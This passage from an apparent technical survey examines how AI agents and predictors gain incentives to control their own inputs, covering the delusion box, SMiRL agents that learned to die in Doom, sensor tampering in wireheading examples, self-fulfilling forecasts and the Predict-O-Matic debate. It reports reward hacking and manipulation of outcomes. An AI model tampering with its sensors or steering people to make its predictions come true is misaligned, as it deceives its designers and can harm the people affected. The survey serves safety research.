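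SMiRL agents found easy ways to avoid surprise, even in the environments that Berseth and colleagues chose for being unstable. In Doom, the agents learned to die as soon as possible, because each new life began in a familiar place. Berseth and colleagues had to make them invulnerable during training to prevent this. In Tetris, an agent could end the game quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower, which left most of the board empty. Berseth and colleagues therefore cleared the board after each loss and continued the episode, so that losing no longer helped the agent avoid surprise. The agents learned the intended skills after the designers removed these shortcuts.

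A delusion box would be a much better way for an agent to avoid surprise, because it would work in any world. The agent would then have no reason to learn to control an unstable environment, as SMiRL did when it learned to play Tetris.

### Combining surprise with other aims

Making predictability only part of an agent's reward can keep it from settling for a trivial solution. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues did this in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), with a system that sets hourly electricity prices for simulated office workers. The system was rewarded mainly for reducing the cost of the energy the workers used. When SMiRL's reward for predictability was added with a weight of 0.12, the system reached equally good prices in roughly 50,000 training steps instead of 110,000. With a weight of 0.25 or more, it settled on worse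 prices than a system without the extra reward. Arnold and colleagues suggest that too much weight on avoiding surprise may have kept it from exploring.

The system observed the workers' energy use, so it could make its observations more predictable by making the workers more regular. Arnold and colleagues intended this, and describe the added reward as an incentive to reduce day-to-day changes in people's energy use. With this reward, the simulated workers became more consistent, but they crowded their energy use into the hours just before prices rose. Arnold and colleagues note that such a peak could harm the electricity grid if many buildings did the same, a risk that their reward left out.

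Another approach is to let the agent choose between seeking surprise and avoiding it. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier systems that alternated between these aims after fixed periods. In the paper's own method, the agent learns which to pursue. It picks one aim at the start of each episode and scores the choice at the end by the percentage difference, in either direction, between the entropy of its states and that of an agent acting at random. Suppose random behaviour gives an entropy of 10, avoiding surprise gives 9 and seeking it gives 14. The scores are then 10% for avoiding surprise and 40% for seeking it, so the agent will learn to seek surprise.

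Hugessen and colleagues first tested agents with a single aim. In a static maze, the agent that avoided surprise found the trivial solution of standing still, even without a delusion box. In a world of randomly moving butterflies, the same kind of agent caught them, because each capture left fewer moving objects. It also solved Tetris, but it scored zero in the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road.

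The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze, where it found the goal, and to avoid it in Tetris. In a large butterfly world, it avoided surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. In a small one, seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount, so the agent chose to seek surprise and learned to stay away from the butterflies. It did well in Freeway, but in Space Invaders and some other games, controlling entropy had little to do with playing well.

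This agent escapes the dark room because its score depends on how much it can change its entropy, in either direction. But it doesn't value knowledge of the world, so it would still have a reason to use a delusion box. In the games that Hugessen and colleagues describe as grids of filled and empty squares, entropy can't fall below zero, so a constant stream could score at most 100%. If the box could more than double the entropy by filling the squares with noise, the agent would choose noise over a constant stream because it would score higher, even though the agent would learn nothing about the game from either.

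## Objectives meant to remove the incentive

An agent that seeks entropy will leave a dark room, but it may settle in front of a screen of noise. Researchers have proposed other objectives that address the delusion box more directly. An agent's utility could depend on its knowledge, or on the state of the world rather than on its observations. A designer could also forbid actions that distort the agent's evidence, or score predictions only when they could not have affected the outcome. Each proposal removes some of the incentive to control inputs but has its own weakness.

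### Utility for ruling out hypotheses

Ring and Orseau give the knowledge-seeking agent the utility

u(h) = −ρ(h)

Since ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that still fit the history, utility rises whenever an observation rules some of them out. The horizon gives a weight of 1 to the step exactly m steps ahead and 0 to every other step, so the agent values only how much it will know at that step. The framework calls for utilities between 0 and 1, and this one is negative, but adding 1 to it would not change any of the agent's choices.

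The earlier example of Solomonoff induction with four programs illustrates what this agent values. After the first observation in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 0, ρ(h) is 14/16, and it then falls to 6/16, 5/16 and 1/16. The two largest falls come at the second and fourth observations, the two that the predictor got wrong. Ring and Orseau call this agent the opposite, in many ways, of the prediction-seeking agent, because it learns most when an observation violates its expectations.

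Now suppose the agent knows that the box works and sends it the program "output 0". It is certain of observing 0, so ρ(o | ha) = 1 and

ρ(hao) = ρ(ha) · ρ(o | ha) = ρ(ha)

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explained that an agent can fake a reward but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own observations. Such an observation rules nothing out, so the agent gains nothing from it. Orseau thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial aim that an agent cannot fake.

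Other programs for the box don't help either. The box computes its output from the inner observation, so the output can't contain more information about the inner environment than that observation did. A program that swaps black and white loses no information, so the agent would be indifferent between it and the identity program. Blurring the image can only reduce what the agent learns.

### Statement 4 and its limits

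Ring and Orseau's Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". While the agent keeps sending a constant program, ρ(h) can't fall below the total weight of the hypotheses with a working box. If it watches the inner environment instead, it can reduce ρ(h) towards the weight of the one real program. For the weights used earlier, the limit is 2⁻⁵⁰ with the box and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ without it.

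Both numbers are so close to zero that the two utilities differ by less than one part in a thousand trillion. An ideal agent acts on any difference, however small, but a real system would miss this one if its utility estimates were even slightly off. Taking the logarithm of ρ(h) solves the problem, because the system then compares 50 bits with 1,000 bits.

The word "consistently" matters because the knowledge-seeking agent may still use the box a few times as an experiment. An agent that isn't sure whether a box exists can find out by sending it a program, and it values that information. It may then stop when it has nothing more to learn from the box.

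The optimal agent here is the informed version described earlier, so the argument doesn't directly cover an agent that is still learning. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) partly fills this gap by proving that, for a class of horizons, the learning agent's behaviour approaches the best possible. The proof covers deterministic worlds, including those with Ring and Orseau's box.

Orseau warned against taking "seeking knowledge" to mean learning to predict every possible future. An agent with that goal could succeed by jumping into a trap where it observed the same thing whatever it did, since its predictions would then be perfect. The prediction-seeking agent would value the trap as highly as a delusion box, but the knowledge-seeking agent gives it no value because being there rules out no hypotheses.

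### The noise trap

The utility −ρ(h) counts every improbable observation as knowledge, including random ones. Each flip of a fair coin halves ρ(h) because it rules out the programs that implied the other result, but this doesn't help the agent predict the next flip.

Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In a noisy one, it might stare at a detuned television forever, and he accepted that one could call this "self-delusion". Ring and Orseau's box can't produce fresh randomness because it runs a deterministic program, but a robot with the 2011 agent's objective might be able to connect its camera cable to a source of static. It would then be replacing its observations with noise, rather than with the constant stream a prediction-seeking agent would choose.

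*AIXIjs* demonstrates the problem in a grid of 100 squares. A tile next to the agent's starting position produces random observations from a large set. Two of the three agents compared are entropy-seeking. One's utility is minus the probability of each observation, and the other's is the observation's surprisal. Both stayed at the tile and stopped exploring. The third agent gets utility for information gain, which means becoming more certain about which hypothesis is true. It ignored the tile and explored the grid normally.

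An entropy-seeking agent can also go wrong without a noisy tile. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, consider programs that may stop and produce no further observations. In their example, the agent is in one of two possible worlds. One action produces an observation only 10% of the time, but that observation reveals which world is real. The other produces a 0 half of the time in both worlds, so it reveals nothing. If the agent calculates entropy without rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, it gives the first action a value of 0.43 and the second 0.5. It therefore prefers the action that teaches it nothing, because it treats the chance that observations will stop as a chance to learn. Rescaling the probabilities removes the error.

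### How information gain excludes noise

Let w(q) be the probability that the agent gives to hypothesis q, and H(w) the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how unsure the agent is about which hypothesis is true. The information gain from an observation o is the fall in that entropy:

gain(o) = H(w) − H(w | o)

The agent chooses actions by their expected gain, averaged over the observations that might follow. *AIXIjs* shows that this average equals

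expected gain = Σ_q w(q) · D(q‖ρ)

D(q‖ρ) is the divergence between hypothesis q's prediction of the next observation and the agent's overall prediction, which mixes the predictions of all the hypotheses. If all the hypotheses give the same probabilities for the next observation, every divergence is zero and the agent expects to learn nothing, however random the observation is.

The same quantity can be written as a subtraction:

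expected gain = H(ρ) − Σ_q w(q) · H(q)

H(ρ) is the agent's uncertainty about the next observation. The second term is the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. This remaining uncertainty is noise, and the formula removes it.

For example, suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. Its overall probability of heads is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The noise is 1 bit for the fair coin and 0.47 bits for the biased one, which averages to 0.73 bits. The expected gain from one flip is the difference, about 0.15 bits.

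The first formula gives the same answer. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it has. If it sees heads, the probability that the coin is biased rises to 64%, which leaves 0.94 bits of uncertainty. If it sees tails, the probability falls to 17%, which leaves 0.65 bits. The average is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.85 bits, which is 0.15 bits less than at the start.

The table compares this coin with three other sources, in bits:

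| Source | Uncertainty about the next observation | Noise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television showing one of 256 equally likely patterns | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Coin that is either fair or biased | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Lamp that is either always on or always off | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction-seeking agent would choose the wall, and an entropy-seeking agent would choose the television. An agent that seeks information gain would look at the lamp once, then turn to the coin until it was nearly sure of the coin's type. Once the agent knows how the delusion box works, a constant program in the box has the same row as the wall, so an agent that seeks information gain has no reason to keep using it.

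Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined a knowledge-seeking agent for all computable worlds, including random ones. They showed that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it couldn't escape. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, so it finds out what it would see if it switched off the box, which a prediction-seeking agent has no need to know.

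### When there is nothing left to learn

What the agent explores depends on the hypotheses it starts with. In another *AIXIjs* experiment, one tile in the grid contained a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The table shows the average share of reachable tiles that each agent visited in 200 steps:

| Utility | Agent considers each tile separately | Agent knows there is exactly one dispenser |
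|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Minus the probability of the observation | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Surprisal of the observation | 72.7% | 65.9% |

An agent that knew there was only one dispenser had nothing left to learn once it found it. The agent that sought information gain then wandered at random, because every action had zero value. The two entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser, the only remaining source of noise. The dispenser was also the only source of reward, and both agents collected more reward than an agent that sought reward, a result that *AIXIjs* could not explain.

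An agent with nothing left to learn has no reason to prefer or avoid the delusion box, so its random wandering may take it there. The prediction-seeking agent becomes similarly indifferent once it has learned to predict a deterministic world perfectly.

Designers can also use information gain as one part of an agent, but this doesn't remove the incentives that come with the agent's other aims. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes an agent called BayesExp, which normally seeks reward but switches to seeking information for a while when it expects to learn enough. These periods become rarer as there is less left to learn. BayesExp would still have a reward-seeking agent's incentive to use the box, and its exploration would make it more likely to find it.

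An agent whose only aim is information avoids this problem but is of limited use. Hibbard points out that its utility function and horizon are very specialised, while designers need a way to stop self-delusion in agents built for many purposes. An agent that explores thoroughly enough may also eventually try something that destroys or disables it, as the title of *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* suggests. Its exploration may put people and animals at risk too, because an experiment that harms them can be just as informative as one that doesn't.

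### Rewarding progress in prediction

Calculating information gain exactly requires a probability for every hypothesis, which no real system can store when the hypotheses are all possible programs. Schmidhuber proposed a reward that a system with a limited predictor can use. Each time the predictor improves, the reward is how many fewer bits the new version needs than the old one to encode the same history.

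*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) explains why the reward depends on improvement in compression. An agent rewarded for having a history that was easy to compress could stay in the dark, and one rewarded for a history full of information could sit in front of white noise. Neither darkness nor noise gives a lasting reward for progress, because the predictor soon compresses the darkness as well as it ever will and never learns to compress the noise.

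Suppose the agent has watched 100 flips of the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. While it believes the coin is fair, it needs 100 bits to encode the flips. After learning the bias, it needs about 47, so its reward is about 53. This saving is the divergence that learning removed. The remaining 47 bits are the entropy of the flips, and the agent earns no reward for avoiding such entropy. Turning to a blank wall would reduce the bits needed to encode future observations, but the reward compares two predictors on the same history.

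Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box a generator of white noise. The agent's predictor improves only when the agent opens a red box, so the agent learns to open the next unopened red one. In another paper, Schmidhuber assumes that building a model of the world is good and sets aside the worry that "curiosity may kill the cat".

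An agent with limited computing power has a new way to delude itself. A short program can produce millions of digits that look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule. The agent could have the delusion box run such a program, receive digits it can't yet predict, then discover the rule and collect a large reward. An ideal agent would gain nothing, because it could calculate the digits in advance. Orseau's claim that an agent can't fake knowledge therefore depends on unlimited computing power. The machine described earlier, which generates complicated data and later reveals its starting number, relies on the same weakness.

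### Utility for the state of the world

Hibbard's proposal keeps the designer's original aim but changes what the utility function refers to. The agent uses its history to learn a model of the environment, including parts it can't currently observe, and then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief, not from anything he can see or hear. A false picture of happy dogs would not satisfy him if he knew it was false.

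One of his examples is close to the problem of the prediction-seeking agent. The environment contains a variable s that is either true or false and takes a new random value every four steps. At each step, the agent guesses what s will be at the next step, and it gets utility 1 if the guess is correct. The agent also has a simple delusion box, a switch that, when on, makes it observe a value it has chosen instead of s.

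With the switch off, the agent can guess correctly at three steps out of four, because s doesn't change. At the fourth step, it has an even chance. Its average utility is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If it leaves the switch on, it no longer knows what s is, and its average falls to 0.5. Hibbard concludes that the agent will not delude itself. A prediction-seeking agent's utility depends on predicting the observation rather than s. In the same world, it would get 0.875 with the switch off and 1 with the switch on, so it would leave the switch on.

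The agent has to understand the switch before it can avoid it. Hibbard gives it a training period with a separate utility function that rewards learning. During training, the agent turns the switch on for a step or two, changes its observation, and turns the switch off. The observation then returns to its old value, so the agent can conclude that something other than the observation has been storing that value. Its model then contains s and the observation as separate variables, and the utility function can refer to s.

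The agent has a reason to keep watching only while it needs information. In this example, it needs to look just once every four steps, when s takes its new value. At the other three steps, it could turn the switch on without losing anything. Hibbard notes more generally that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations to know what is happening, so it has no reason to prefer them to the output of a box. In his other example, the world usually follows a fixed cycle but departs from it with a probability of 1% at each step, so the agent never becomes certain enough to stop watching.

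Hibbard states several limits. His two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must begin as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that this approach won't work in every possible environment, but expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what an agent will find.

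Everitt and Hutter think the main drawback is the need for a description. A phrase like "make humans happy" is hard to specify, and if the agent's model is a neural network, its designers may not know which part of it represents a human. They also show that a utility function over the state of the world can still favour self-delusion, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. For example, the function could give full utility to any state in which the reward sensor reads 1. For a predictor, the equivalent mistake would be to match "what I have to predict" to the camera's output instead of the scene in front of the camera, making the agent prediction-seeking again.

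### Restricting what the agent may do

Everitt and Hutter proposed *value reinforcement learning* to avoid writing the utility function by hand. The agent starts with several possible utility functions and treats its reward as evidence about which is correct. They prove that without constraints, such an agent makes the same choices as an ordinary reward-seeking agent, so it still has an incentive to wirehead.

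Their chess example shows why. The agent is considering two outcomes, a neutral position with a utility of 0 and a loss. It thinks there is a 2/3 probability that the true utility of losing is −1 and a 1/3 probability that it is 1. If the agent loses deliberately and makes its sensor always report 1, the report seems to prove that losing is good. The agent foresees that it will then believe it has a utility of 1. It therefore prefers losing this way, which is easy, to the neutral position, even though it won't have learned what is valuable.

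Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a restriction on actions. For each state s that an action might lead to, the agent calculates two probabilities for every possible reward r. B(r | s) is how likely it is to observe r, taking into account anything it has done to the sensor. C(r | s) is how likely r is to be the state's true utility, according to the utility functions it considers possible. The agent may take the action only if

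B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

If the agent loses the game with a sensor that always reports 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it 1/3, so the agent may not take that action. If it loses with an honest sensor, B and C both give that reward a probability of 1/3 and the action is allowed, but its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The agent therefore prefers the neutral position.

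Under this restriction, the agent's average belief after observing the reward equals its belief beforehand. With an honest sensor, the agent has a 2/3 chance of learning that losing is bad and a 1/3 chance of learning that it is good, which matches what it already thought. It can still learn from the reward it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's fridge example, you should learn whether there is milk inside from what you see, not from your decision to look. They adapted the principle from Stuart Armstrong.

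They also ran a small experiment in which an agent could choose any of 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse it, always report −3 or always report 3. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. In most settings of the experiment, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

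The result covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is working, and the designer has to arrange this, for example by identifying a few states in which the sensor is certainly working. Everitt and Hutter also say that self-delusion is still possible, although the agent no longer has an incentive for it. In the neutral chess position, both utility functions give 0, so a sensor that always reported 0 would pass the test, but the agent has no reason to break its sensor in this way.

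The method doesn't apply directly to the prediction-seeking agent, which has no uncertainty about its utility function. A designer could adapt it by letting the agent act only if its prediction of the next image it will receive matches its prediction of the next image the inner environment will output. This would rule out a constant program in the delusion box, because the agent would be certain of receiving a black image but not of the inner environment producing one. However, the agent could still point its camera at a blank wall, since both predictions would be of a blank image, and avoid learning about anything else.

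### Scoring forecasts that could not affect the outcome

Some predictors influence what they predict through their predictions. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast about it. Reading a forecast of 10% doesn't change what people do, so the chance stays the same, but a forecast of 95% leads them to withdraw their money, which raises the chance to 95%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.09 for announcing 10% and about 0.05 for announcing 95%, so it scores better by causing the withdrawals.

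Armstrong proposed a counterfactual oracle, a type of oracle, which is an AI system that only answers questions. After the oracle answers, a random process decides whether anyone will see the answer. In a small share of cases, say 1%, the process hides the answer from everyone, and a machine later scores it against what happened. In all other cases, people read the answer and the oracle gets a fixed score, however accurate the answer was.

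The bank forecaster now gains nothing by causing a panic, because its score depends only on cases where nobody reads the forecast. In those cases, the bank has a 10% chance of failing. An answer of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with about 0.81 for an answer of 95%. The forecaster therefore answers 10%, and it gives the same answer when people will read it, because it has no advance information about which case it is in.

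Such an oracle estimates what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The estimate is useful when readers can't change the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather, and it can also serve as a warning. If the oracle predicts that a bridge will collapse, engineers can repair the bridge and make the prediction false. But the oracle can't tell them whether the bridge will be safe after those repairs, because they make them only after reading the answer. They could ask about a particular repair, but only if they were prepared to carry it out when the answer stays hidden.

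The scores also arrive slowly. If the process hides 1% of answers, 1,000 questions produce only about 10 scores to learn from. Hiding more answers would speed up learning but leave people with fewer to read. An answer that the oracle had no incentive to distort can still cause harm when people read it, just as an honest forecast might start a run on a weak bank.

Hiding the oracle's answer doesn't stop the oracle from tampering with its own observations (a "delusion box"). If it can alter the camera or the file that records the outcome, it can make the recorded outcome easy to predict, whether or not anyone reads its answer. The proposal therefore assumes that the oracle can only give answers.

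A designer could extend the idea to an agent that acts. At random steps, a device would replace the agent's action with a standard one that set the box to the identity program, and the agent would get a score only for its predictions at those steps. Its choice at such a step couldn't affect the observation it had to predict, but it could still make that observation predictable by taping over the lens or parking the robot in front of a wall at an earlier step. To remove this incentive, the agent would have to care only about its score at the current step, which is the aim of the myopic training methods in the next section. Every action would then be worth the same to the agent, as for a predictor that only watches.

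### What each proposal assumes about the box

Ring and Orseau's argument assumes that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists. The proposed solutions need different knowledge, and some of them require it of the designer instead of the agent:

| Proposal | What the agent must know | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for information gain | Nothing at first, since it can learn about the box by trying it | Nothing about the box |
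| Utility over a learned model | How the box changes its observations | A description that matches the right part of the model |
| Restricted actions | Which rewards it will observe after tampering | Some states in which the sensor is honest |
| Counterfactual scoring | Nothing | Every way in which the predictor could affect the outcome or the record of it |

Ignorance affects these agents differently. An agent that seeks information is more likely to try a box it doesn't understand, because trying it is informative. If Hibbard's agent didn't know about its switch and turned it on by accident, it would mistake values it had chosen for the state of the world. It would have no incentive to be deceived, but it couldn't detect the deception. Everitt and Hutter's agent could likewise break its sensor through an action whose effect it didn't foresee.

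Under counterfactual scoring, the incentive for input control returns if the predictor plans its behaviour to raise its score and finds a way to affect the outcome that the designer overlooked.

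## Whether systems trained only to predict acquire the incentive

Ring and Orseau's agent plans for accuracy, but most real predictors don't plan. A credit-scoring model, for example, calculates a prediction from an applicant's data using numbers, called parameters, that a separate training process has already adjusted to fit past cases. The model can be very accurate even if nothing in it represents accuracy as an aim.

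The usual training method is gradient descent. At each step, the training program measures the model's error on some examples, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would have changed that error, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces it. This calculation treats the examples as fixed, so the gradient leaves out any benefit a different prediction would have had by leading people to behave more predictably.

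Ordinary training therefore gives a model no direct incentive to control its inputs, even when its predictions affect the world. But its predictions may still drift towards self-fulfilling ones, and a designer can reintroduce the incentive by changing how the system learns.

### Predictions that change their own data

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions "performative" because they influence the outcome they are about. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. If ℓ is the model's error on a single case Z, its average error on the data it helps to produce is the performative risk:

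PR(θ) = expected value of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice in this formula, because they determine both the predictions and the data. That gives two different senses in which a model can be the best one:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this model produces.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, counting the different data that each model would produce.

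A stable model is the best forecast given its data, while the criterion for an optimal model also rewards making the data easier to predict, which is input control.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version of their example, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5), where p is the forecast probability of heads. The table splits the expected Brier penalty into entropy and divergence, as before:

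| | Forecast | True probability of heads | Entropy | Divergence | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven percentage points. It has the lower penalty because exaggerating makes the coin more biased, which reduces the entropy by more than the error adds to the penalty.

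Retraining leads to the stable forecast, 0.75. If the first forecast is 0.5, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.7. That raises the true probability to 0.74, and the forecasts that follow are 0.74, 0.748 and so on. They never reach 0.833, because each round of training selects only the forecast that would have best fitted the latest flips.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the error function is smooth and curved enough and if a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. Without these conditions, retraining may never reach one. Perdomo and colleagues also give conditions under which stable and optimal models lie close together, as they do in the coin example.

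In general, the two can be far apart, so *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops methods that minimise performative risk directly. Training with these methods gives the system the incentive that ordinary retraining lacks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, compares the subject to Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and another responds. An optimal model resembles a first player who has anticipated the response.

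### When two forecasts would both come true

Suppose a musician plays each day in either the north square or the south square, and a website publishes the probability that she will choose the north. If the forecast is below 90%, she flips a coin to choose. If it is 90% or more, a crowd gathers in the north square and she always plays there.

Forecasts of 50% and 100% are both fixed points, meaning each equals the probability it brings about. Under the logarithmic score, the 50% forecast has an average surprisal of 1 bit per day and the 100% forecast has 0 bits, so an agent that planned for accuracy would announce 100%.

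A model that the website retrains on past days may never get there. If it starts at 60%, the musician flips her coin and is in the north on half the days, so the forecast falls to 50% and stays there. Small experiments wouldn't help, because a forecast of 55% leaves her behaviour unchanged and raises the average surprisal to about 1.007 bits. The model would have to jump to 90% to get the better score. But if the first forecast happened to be 95%, retraining would take it to 100%. Whether retraining leads to 50% or 100% therefore depends on the first forecast, regardless of which scores better.

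Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three fixed points. A newspaper publishes a forecast p that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and the true probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the forecaster announces 10%, 60% or 90%, the true probability of a run matches the forecast. Retraining leads to 10% from any forecast below 60% and to 90% from any forecast above it. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% both have an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence can do better by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement raises the true probability to 94.6%, still short of the announced 100%, and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054.

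Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the probabilities it brings about, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For a question with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as the designer likes, but the rule still scores some fixed points higher than others. With three or more possible answers, no rule can guarantee such accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI system may be safer if its training holds the outcome probabilities fixed at each update, as retraining and gradient descent do.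 The system then reaches a fixed point that depends on accidents such as its starting values, rather than choosing one to serve a goal.

### The argument that a strong predictor would choose

An online post called *Predictors as Agents* argued that a powerful enough predictor would choose its fixed point after all. It imagines a model that learns to predict the future images from a camera in an AI laboratory. The researchers consult its predictions when they decide whom to hire or what to study, so the predictions affect what the camera later records. The argument then runs as follows:

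1. A powerful model will learn that its own predictions are among the causes of what it has to predict.
2. To be accurate, it must therefore output a fixed point.
3. In a complicated world there are many fixed points, and some are easier to predict accurately than others.
4. Training favours accuracy, so the model will output the fixed point on which it scores best.

In one of the post's examples, two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he may spread rumours about her and provoke the denunciation. If it predicts that she will support him, he may make peace with her and win her support. The model would output whichever story was simpler to predict. In an extreme case, it might find a speech that makes everyone who hears it behave in a very predictable and harmful way.

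The author later added a note at the top of the post saying that the argument is wrong. Suppose there are two fixed points, A and B, and the model currently outputs A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Because each prediction brings itself about, A then happens 70% of the time and B 30%. Training pushes the model to match this distribution, which it already does, so the proportions stay the same. If B is easier to predict in detail, the model will predict B well and A poorly, and training will improve its predictions of A without shifting probability from A to B.

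The error is in the fourth step. Training favours accuracy on data that already exist. A model that always output B would have a lower error on the data it would produce, but gradient descent never compares errors on the data that different models would produce. The author still expected the model to give more weight to fixed points that are simple for it to learn, and thought the results might look strange.

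### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's October 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* made the question widely known among people who discuss AI safety online. Its characters wonder whether a very powerful prediction machine will make self-fulfilling predictions and whether it will use them to shape the world. The LessWrong page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* points out that a prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. A retrained model may then have no fixed point and may keep changing its forecast.

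John_Maxwell (2019) argued in a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, that the machine wouldn't look for fixed points unless someone built it to. A learning program that finds data about itself treats them like any other data. Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who thinks that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing this prediction, she realises that it might cause a sell-off and make itself false, so she looks for one that would stay true after people read it. That search is an extra step, and a program that only maps inputs to predictions doesn't perform it. The machine also can't look up what it is about to predict, because it hasn't finished working that out. If it tried to simulate itself, the simulated machine would have to simulate itself too, and so on without end.

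Two commenters, evhub and Bunthut, doubted that this protects us. evhub argued that training tends to produce simple models, and that a model that has to represent itself could use its own prediction machinery to do so, which would avoid storing the same information twice. Bunthut pointed out that the machine doesn't need a detailed simulation of itself. A rough belief about what kind of predictions it makes could be enough, and acting on that belief would make the belief correct.

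Lukas Finnveden, also commenting on John_Maxwell's post, attributed much of the disagreement to the method of training. If a designer trains the machine on a fixed set of past cases and then freezes it, its predictions can't affect the data that determine its score. But if the machine makes predictions about the real future and the designer adjusts it according to what happens next, versions that find fixed points will score better than versions that don't. Finnveden was confident that a method which made random changes until something worked would produce a machine that looks for fixed points. Maxwell replied that gradient descent doesn't work this way, because it never "plays the future forward".

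Vanessa Kosoy gave a case in which a predictor drifts towards predictability although nothing in it plans. At each round, the predictor draws either A or B at random according to its current beliefs and announces it. If it announces A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it announces B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that its announcements have no effect and simply estimates how often B occurs. If it announces B in a share f of the rounds, the share in which B happens is

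f + 0.01(1 − f)

B occurs slightly more often than the predictor announces it, because predictions of A sometimes fail. If the predictor announces B half of the time, B will occur 50.5% of the time. The predictor will then revise its estimate upwards, and it will eventually announce B every time. In *Predictors as Agents*, by contrast, the proportions of A and B stayed at 70% and 30% because both predictions were perfectly self-fulfilling.

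The drift makes the world more predictable in this case, but it moves toward the predictions that most reliably cause themselves, not those with the best score. The website's forecast for the musician, for example, moved from 60% to 50%, which took it further from the forecast that would have had no surprisal.

Demski described a similar process in which a person often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow its answer. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski thought the machine and the person together carry out an optimisation that neither is aiming at. In a later post, *FixDT* (2023), he presented a formal theory of how an agent might choose among self-fulfilling beliefs.

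Kosoy also warned that if a predictor considers a very wide range of hypotheses, some may be planning agents themselves. Such a hypothesis could predict accurately to gain influence, then make a prediction designed to change the world for its own purposes. This would be a risk even if the training method gave the predictor as a whole no reason to control its inputs.

### Krueger's unit tests

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's data caused by the system's own outputs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether a learner that is supposed to ignore its effect on later data does so. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and "hidden" if the learner acts as though the incentive weren't there. In the musician example, the incentive to announce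 100% is present, but retraining hides it.

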